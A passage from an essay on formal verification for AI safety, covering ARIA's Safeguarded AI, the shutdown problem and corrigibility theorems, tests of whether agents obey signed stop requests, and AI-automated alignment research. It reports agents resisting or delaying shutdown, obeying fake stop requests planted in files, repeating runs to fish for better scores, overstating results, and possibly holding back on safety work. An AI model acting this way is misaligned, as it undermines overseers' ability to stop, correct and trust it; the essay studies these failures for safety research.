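The British research agency ARIA funded work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA (2024) described the aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped for the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set a target of a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

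ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. Each new frontier model had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought that, more likely than not, he would have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools.

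ARIA later dropped the second phase of its projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

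ARIA's reasons for the two changes were that AI developed faster than the plan allowed for and that the people who create the risk looked unlikely to adopt the result. It didn't cite a failed theorem for either change. A perfect world model would not have solved the adoption problem.

The results so far are preparatory. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically, and identified the most promising uses. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some theory projects have closed, others continue, and funding is still available for cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration of the tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. This is sensible because the specification concerns data packets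 and needs no model of electricity, water or people. It also brings the programme much closer to ordinary software verification. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### The shutdown problem

People who can stop and correct an AI system don't need a complete definition of harm in advance, because they can intervene when they see a harm that nobody defined. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts this. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out what corrigibility requires. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their criteria as five conditions. The agent must:

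1. shut down when people press its off switch
2. not stop them from pressing it
3. not press it itself, or cause others to
4. create only successors that also accept shutdown
5. otherwise pursue its goal as usual

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if people shut it down first, which has a 50% chance of happening. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 5. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 9, so it does. If its designers instead award 20 points for being shut down, the agent will press the switch itself.

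They could instead award what the agent would have earned by continuing, which here is 10 points. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the switch or pressing it, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch or making sure that a program it writes can be shut down. Nayebi notes that this method, known as utility indifference, does not ensure honesty or pass corrigibility on to successors. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Soares and colleagues showed that designing a stably indifferent agent remained an unsolved problem. This work therefore gave engineers a good list of requirements but no design that meets them.

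*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes deliberately building an AI that wants to press its own off switch. Its designers would put the switch outside an inner sandbox but inside an outer one that is harder to escape. The AI would therefore become able to reach the switch, and would turn itself off, before it became able to escape into the world. The paper states this as an informal theorem, which assumes that the designers anticipate every dangerous capability, that capabilities don't make large sudden jumps, that the AI really has the intended goal, and that people don't carry on regardless after a shutdown. A prover could easily formalise the theorem but could not establish any of these assumptions.

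### An agent that is unsure what people want

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described the off-switch game, in which an agent has a reason to keep its off switch. The agent's goal is to satisfy a particular human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

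Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of costing her 20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and stops the agent in the bad one, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, if u is the unknown value of the action and E means the average, then

E[ max(u, 0) ] ≥ max( E[u], 0 )

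so waiting is never worse than the other two choices.

The theorem assumes that the human decides correctly. If she is right with probability q, waiting in this example is worth 13q − 6, which beats acting only when q is above about 54%. If the agent gathers more evidence and becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the human is right more than 98% of the time. The agent therefore defers less as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. *The Veto Variable* also reports that, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted, an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

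The assumption that matters most to an engineer is that the agent in the game is already trying to do what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game assumes this, and that getting an AI to do it is a difficult open problem. The game shows why such an agent would accept shutdown, but not how to build one.

### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley asked which preferences would lead an agent to interfere with its off switch, and Thorstad (2026) sets out his argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the argument, an agent can leave the switch alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or press it itself. Thornley makes six assumptions, most of which are standard in decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens as a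 result of its actions, not about whether it tried to tamper with the switch.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when it keeps running over what it expects when the switch is pressed, and will reliably press the switch if it has the opposite preference. The core of the proof is that the agent wants its preferred outcome to be more likely, and tampering with the switch makes it more likely.

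Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His example is a dog that prefers eating something to leaving it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but also prefer to obey an order to stop, and it could take the order as evidence that something has gone wrong. So Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that real AI systems will resist shutdown. But an engineer who relies on his reply has to make the agent respect people's requests and confirm that it does, which brings back the difficulty of the off-switch game.

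The theorem is more useful as a guide to design, because it implies that a safe agent should have no preference between short and long runs. Thornley's solution is an agent that prefers 3 coins to 1 in runs of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. This lack of preference has to be a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, which would mean regarding the two runs as equally good. If the agent regarded 1 coin in a short run and 3 coins in a short run as each exactly as good as 9 coins in a long run, it would have to regard 1 coin and 3 coins in a short run as equally good, and it would be useless as a coin collector.

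Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave this way in simulated grids. If Pr(l) is the chance that an agent's run has length l, they measure neutrality by

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. According to Thorstad, the agents were nearly as neutral as possible and collected nearly as many coins as they could in runs of each length.

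Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it first presses a button that lengthens the run. An ordinary agent gets 100 coins, while a neutral one presses the button half the time and gets 50.5 on average. Some of that loss comes from the neutrality the designers wanted, and an operator who wants 100 coins can lengthen the run herself. It is more worrying that the neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time when doing so uses up no coins. Neutrality helps when resisting shutdown does use up coins, because an agent that resists then ends up with fewer coins for any given run length.

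An engineer would also have to define the length of a run to use the method on a language model. The length is obvious in a grid with a step counter, but much less so for a model that operates as thousands of copies, pauses for days, and leaves notes for its successors.

### Nayebi's five-part score

Nayebi begins with an impossibility result about an agent that maximises its total future reward. If the agent never earns any reward after shutdown, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, it will choose catastrophe over shutdown. If it can also rewire its own reward to exceed anything it could earn otherwise, it will do that. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five conditions in such settings. This result follows largely from the premises, which set the reward for shutdown below the reward for catastrophe.

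Nayebi's own design drops that premise by rewarding obedience directly. The agent's score has five parts, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Designers choose the weights so that the earlier parts take priority. For example, if the task is always worth between −10 and 10, the weights could be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting then loses 86 points, because the first part falls from +1 to −1. Truthfulness, caution and the task can change the score by at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves this in his first theorem for a single decision and any suitable weights.

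His second theorem allows for mistakes. It bounds the chance that the agent disobeys, lies or does something irreversible by

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

With the weights above, C can be as low as about 2.3, so a one-in-a-million guarantee requires the errors in brackets to total less than about 4 × 10⁻⁷ points. The scoring error is the largest error on any possible history, not the average. A neural network that judges whether statements are true will surely be badly wrong about some of them, and nobody can check every statement.

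The third theorem covers many decisions in a row, but only for agents that give very little weight to future rewards. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γS/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest value of the task. One of these margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, but S is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are all larger. The requirement can therefore be met only if 8γ < 1 − γ, which means γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward three steps away at less than 1/729 of the same reward now, so it can hardly plan at all. Larger weights don't help, because S grows with them. Even with γ = 0.1, a run of ten steps multiplies the bound on failure by about 1.1 billion.

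A version of the theorem for agents that plan ahead would be a good problem for an AI prover, since Nayebi has already written the definitions. But proving it wouldn't give engineers a practical agent, because the design requires approval before every action, and a person who has to approve thousands of commands a day will stop reading them. Nayebi also suggests measuring truthfulness with factual test questions and obedience with the probability that a model produces its stop signal. The proof would then apply to those measurements, which may not accurately reflect truthfulness and obedience.

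Obedience alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the shutdown conditions and still do more harm than good on average, for example if its overseer is careless. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines success by the outcome for people. It also distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the system and all its subagents have stopped, since an agent could obey while a program it started earlier keeps running.

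### When an impossibility theorem helps

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that does nothing unless some program P halts, and then misbehaves, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. An earlier paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, makes a similar argument. It doesn't rule out complex AI without unintended consequences, because an engineer can reject every agent that comes without a proof of safety, just as a sandbox can reject programs that come without one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, notes that many popular summaries took the paper to rule out such AI.

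To get around the limit, Nayebi proposes checking only a fixed number of steps. He claims that a fast randomised program can then decide whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. That claim is too strong as stated. Suppose the environment picks random values for the variables in a logical formula, and the agent misbehaves exactly when those values make the formula true. The probability of misbehaviour is then zero if and only if the formula has no solution, so the program would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Sampling can quickly show that misbehaviour is uncommon, but ordinary testing already does that.

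Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that, in settings they construct, most of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in new situations. Thorstad points out that they treat all those goals as equally likely. This amounts to assuming that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one. Real networks generalise much better than that, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

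Thornley's theorem is more useful than any of these because a designer could try to change each of its assumptions. He dropped the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and obtained a property that others could train into agents and measure. AI provers could do more work of this kind. Given a list of desirable conditions, they could find which combinations contradict each other and identify the smallest such combination. This would spare engineers from attempting impossible designs, though it would not show that any of the remaining designs is good.

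### Stopping a present-day model

Testing how current models respond to shutdown requests is easier than proving anything about them. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each task or session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

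They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models carried on even after verifying the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

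The experiment also showed that the condition "shuts down when asked" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify who must ask. In tests without signatures, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the real stop requests on the command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check signatures. But it stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A model that can't tell real requests from fake ones has to risk either ignoring real ones or obeying fake ones. Signatures make the specification exact, because the model must stop if the signature is valid and ignore the request otherwise.

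Developers could train a model to follow this rule, because a program can score every attempt, and the training would probably make failures rarer. They could not yet prove that the model always follows the rule, because the methods for verifying a model's behaviour on every input don't scale to large language models. Four of the models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions. If the tests had been independent, this would show only that each model's failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.1%. The evidence is weaker than that because the tests reused the same 50 sessions.

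For a model that runs only on its operator's computers, there is a better target for proof:

if the controller receives a stop request with a valid signature, it ends the model's process within one second

The theorem is about the controller, a small program outside the model, so engineers could verify it with existing software verification methods. The model's preferences don't matter as long as it can't interfere with the controller, and a verified sandbox could prevent that interference. The theorem wouldn't cover copies of the model on other computers, although a proved limit on outgoing data would make such copies harder to create.

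It also would not prevent the model from persuading its operator not to send the request. A rule against all persuasion would stop the model from giving the operator good reasons to let it finish, and nobody has a formal definition that separates giving good reasons from manipulation.

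## Whether AI can also choose and state the problems

Manipulation is one of many ideas in AI safety that nobody has defined formally. Now that proofs take little effort to produce, most of the remaining work is choosing definitions and deciding which theorems are worth proving. AI systems might learn to do these tasks too, and a new organisation has raised a large sum to find out how much they can help.

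### Resolution's plan

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded Resolution, a non-profit with Irving as its chief scientist. They think that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years and that AI companies' safety work, which is mostly experimental, is unlikely to show in advance that such AI will be safe. Resolution will pursue many theoretical approaches at once and have AI systems do much of the work.

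An AI system that runs thousands of experiments will produce many results that only look like progress. Resolution argues that theory provides a second filter. If each result has to fit a theory whose predictions survive new experiments, fewer false results get through, so people can safely run more AI systems at once. Models were also good at mathematics by June, as the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture had shown.

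Resolution's founders concede that models lack the best researchers' sense of which theorems to prove, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Experienced people will therefore choose the research directions, much as a professor does in a large laboratory. Resolution also plans to collect data on these choices so that models can learn to choose better.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is funding this with a $160 million grant. Resolution will receive $108 million regardless, and the other $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not working against them. Because their theories describe simplified systems, they would also want experiments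 to back up a formal proof.

In an early project, AI agents formalised resolution of singularities, a theorem from the 1960s about smoothing out the sharp points of shapes defined by polynomial equations. One mathematical theory of how neural networks learn relies on this theorem. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for the formalisation. Agents then carried out the plan in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $135,000. They needed little further help, but a person had chosen the theorem, and the plan closely followed published work. The project is good evidence that formalisation has become cheap, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose what to formalise.

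### Errors that a proof checker accepts

A month before Resolution's launch, Irving co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns about plans like this one. It argues that work by AIs doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage anything.

In one scenario, each generation of AI helps to assess the next, and the assessment ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Some of the tasks involved are crisp, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success. Others are fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these.

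Two such tasks are hard to avoid. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as honesty in staged tests, and have to judge how much that reveals about the model's behaviour in real use. They then have to combine many such results into one estimate.

AI systems will make mistakes in these tasks, and reviewers will probably miss more of them than in human work. Training on human approval rewards a mistake that reviewers overlook as much as a right answer, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. AI systems also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to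 check. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in AI safety the first sign of an error might be a dangerous model already in use.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they share training and blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Counting these papers as independent evidence would make people overconfident, even if every paper reports its own results correctly.

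This problem would remain even if ten machine-checked theorems replaced the ten papers. A proof checker would accept all ten even if they shared a false assumption, and it can't check whether a theorem about a simplified debater applies to a real one. One advantage of formal proofs over ordinary papers is that a program can list the assumptions that several theorems share. However, the list will omit the assumption that the definitions fit real AI systems, because that assumption isn't written in Lean.

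Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These would be scored by how well another system can predict the rest of the research from them. People could then check those few studies carefully. They would have less to read, but they would still need to recognise bad definitions.

### True theorems about nothing

The following invented example would pass any proof checker once somebody added the one-line proof:

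```
structure System where
  oversight : Nat
  deception : Nat

def Safe (s : System) : Prop :=
  s.deception < s.oversight

theorem stronger_oversight_preserves_safety (s : System) (h : Safe s) :
    Safe { s with oversight := s.oversight + 1 }
```

A `System` is just a pair of whole numbers, deception (d) and oversight (o), and the theorem states that if d is less than o, then d is less than o + 1. The theorem's name suggests that strengthening oversight keeps a safe system safe, but the proof would still work if the two numbers were renamed `apples` and `pears`. The code doesn't include a way to measure a real model's deception, or a reason why a model with a deception of 4 and an oversight of 5 should be safe.

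Similarly, in August 2026 a contributor to the LessWrong forum tried to reduce eleven open alignment problems to propositions that are either true or false. The contributor used Anthropic's Fable model to help write them in Lean, along with simple versions of published results and a map of how the problems depend on one another.

A commenter who read the code for debate was unimpressed. The code represented an argument as a tree of claims joined by "and", "or" and "not", and proved that a judge who is right about the basic claims will reach the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly. But a judge who can evaluate every basic claim doesn't need debaters to work through the tree. The published theorems about debate concern a judge who can't work through the tree alone. A second theorem, that one mistaken judgement can make a false claim win, rested on a single example in which the judge's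 mistake produced the wrong verdict.

The commenter found that a third theorem, `debate_truth_separated_from_judge_correction_step`, consisted of trivial inequalities between whole numbers, with variable names taken from debate.

The commenter was also suspicious of how often the code used the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. One axiom was that any system with a property called `CorrectionIntegrity` also has one called `PreservesCorrectionOperator`. This was the project's formal version of the corrigibility problem, so any proof that uses it assumes a solution. The contributor replied that such axioms were hypotheses for others to examine, and that the debate code used none. They did accept the other criticisms, agreed that the third theorem's name was misleading, and later revised the map.

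The attempt was still of some use, because stating the problems exactly forced the contributor to separate two questions usually treated together under corrigibility: whether people's corrections keep working, and whether the channel that reports on them can be trusted. The contributor had also published the code and asked for criticism, so the weaknesses emerged quickly. They are the kind Bowkis and colleagues would expect, because the code compiled and looked like what its author wanted despite them.

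Experts working without such help can also write a weaker definition than they want. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification for AI safety, wanted to certify that a program contains no hidden message. In the email thread Kumar (2025), *contributing to an open problems list*, he proposed a Lean definition that compares two programs. They pass if they compute the same thing, have the same number of symbols, take the same number of steps, and either both or neither leave an input unused. Dougherty pointed out that this is easier to prove than the absence of hidden channels. In ordinary code, for example, `x + y` and `y + x` would pass, yet an AI system could send one bit by choosing between them.

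### Tests of research judgement

The closest evidence on whether AI agents could choose definitions and theorems comes from two experiments in 2026, which tested whether agents can decide for themselves what to try in machine learning.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

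They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect the change. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which one of the human authors called "proof by example".

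The agents also had another AI system review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over, although both had spent less than half their budget for model use. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

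Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Still, both papers scored so low that a more lenient grader would probably have rejected them too.

Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Neither had seen SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

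Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and both overstated in their reports how new and useful their methods were. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This supports Resolution's case for theory, because repeated attempts can't get a false theorem past a proof checker. But a system inclined to oversell its work could still choose an easy definition and give it an impressive name.

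Models do better when somebody else has defined success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that this success may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment work, and expects it to need different abilities from running the experiments.

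These results may not hold for long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which include planning research projects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluator METR, also reports rapid progress. No comparable test covers the choice of definitions. One could adapt the method of Kirgis and colleagues by giving a model the informal aim of an unpublished theory paper, having it write a definition, and asking the paper's authors whether that definition captures what they meant.

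### Is the Riemann proof good news?

Some people took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a bad sign for safety, because a system that can make such leaps in mathematics may soon make them in AI research, before anyone knows how to control the result. Snider agrees that powerful AI is coming soon but thinks the order of events was lucky. Models became superhuman researchers before they could act on their own in the wider world, and Claude was reliable enough to work unsupervised for weeks. There may therefore be a period when AI is good enough to do safety research but not yet too dangerous to trust with it.

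A commenter replied that the proof is good news only if safety research has a solution to find, and excellent news if that solution is lasting and about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But the commenter suspected that every form of alignment would fail once a superintelligence had a strong motive to defeat it. In that case, the same AI system would help little with safety but would be excellent at helping to build more capable AI. Another commenter asked how Snider's "broad real-world autonomy" differs from research at all.

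Snider's account of the order is too generous, because during 2026 agents broke into other organisations' systems and created fake accounts, so they could already act in the world in ways their operators had not intended. He is right that Claude's persistence matters, and he writes that if Claude had called the problem too hard, the mathematician working with it would probably not have noticed anything wrong. But an AI system could hold back on safety research in the same way, and this would be even harder to notice where nobody has stated the problem.

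Alignment has no exact statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which had one for 167 years before anyone proved it. No one can yet prove or disprove that alignment has a solution, though people can still find and solve smaller problems that have exact statements. Bowkis and colleagues add a reason to expect automation to help capabilities work more than safety work at first: people can easily measure whether a model has become more capable. For now, poor research judgement seems to slow both kinds of work. If that judgement improves, researchers who want safety to benefit will need good problems ready.

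### A list of problems worth solving

Yudkowsky complained on Arbital that nobody had named a theorem that would save the world, and part of his complaint is that no list of such problems exists. Such a list is hard to write. When Kumar asked for contributions to one in 2025, Dougherty replied that he often struggled to produce a list for his field because much of his own work was basic engineering.

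Some entries will have to ask for a definition. An early example is Critch (2016), *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, which asks how a program should decide what it controls. Critch describes a game that awards points to a program, the agent:

1. The game searches for a proof that the agent will output 1. It sets A to 1,000,000 if it finds one, and to 0 if it doesn't.
2. The game runs the agent. An output of 1 earns A points, and an output of 2 earns A + 1,000.

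An agent that treats A as fixed outputs 2, since that always earns 1,000 more. The search then finds no proof, so the agent gets only 1,000. An agent that treats the search as partly under its control outputs 1 and gets 1,000,000, if the search is long enough to find the proof. The second agent does better, but nobody had a general definition of control that would explain when to reason this way. An AI system could propose definitions and test them on thousands of such games. People would still have to judge whether a definition that passed every test was the right idea or merely fitted to the games.

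For problems that people can already state, *Formal Conjectures* is a useful model. It contains 1,642 open problems, and contributors have fixed 291 formal statements that didn't mean what their authors intended. Some of these errors were made in the formalisation, and others came from English statements that were incomplete or wrong. For instance, attempts to formalise an Erdős problem about which powers divide the values of a polynomial showed that the original question needed several extra conditions.

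People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The collection also includes 2,144 small test statements that should be true if the definitions are right. Automatic provers regularly try to prove and disprove the open problems, and when they succeed, it is usually because the statement is faulty. As with the Riemann hypothesis, having a statement ready in advance also helped people confirm a later counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. A company that announces a safety theorem should likewise have to prove a statement that other people wrote beforehand.

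A safety list would need to change its statements more often. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, expects definitions and designs to develop together, because a failed design can show that the definition was wrong. Each entry should therefore have numbered versions, and record why anybody would want the result and which bad systems the statement must exclude. An entry for the stop controller in the previous section might look like this:

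| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Operators can always stop an AI agent |
| Statement | If the controller receives a stop request with a valid signature, it ends the model's process within one second |
| Assumptions | The processor behaves as its manual describes, and nobody has stolen the operator's key |
| Likely users | Companies that run agents on their own computers |
| Bad systems to exclude | A controller that restarts the process a moment later, and one that never lets the process start |

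Both bad controllers satisfy the statement, because the first does end the process and the second never has a process to end. A second version should require the controller to start the process when the operator signs a start request, end it within one second of a signed stop request, and keep it off until the operator signs another start request.
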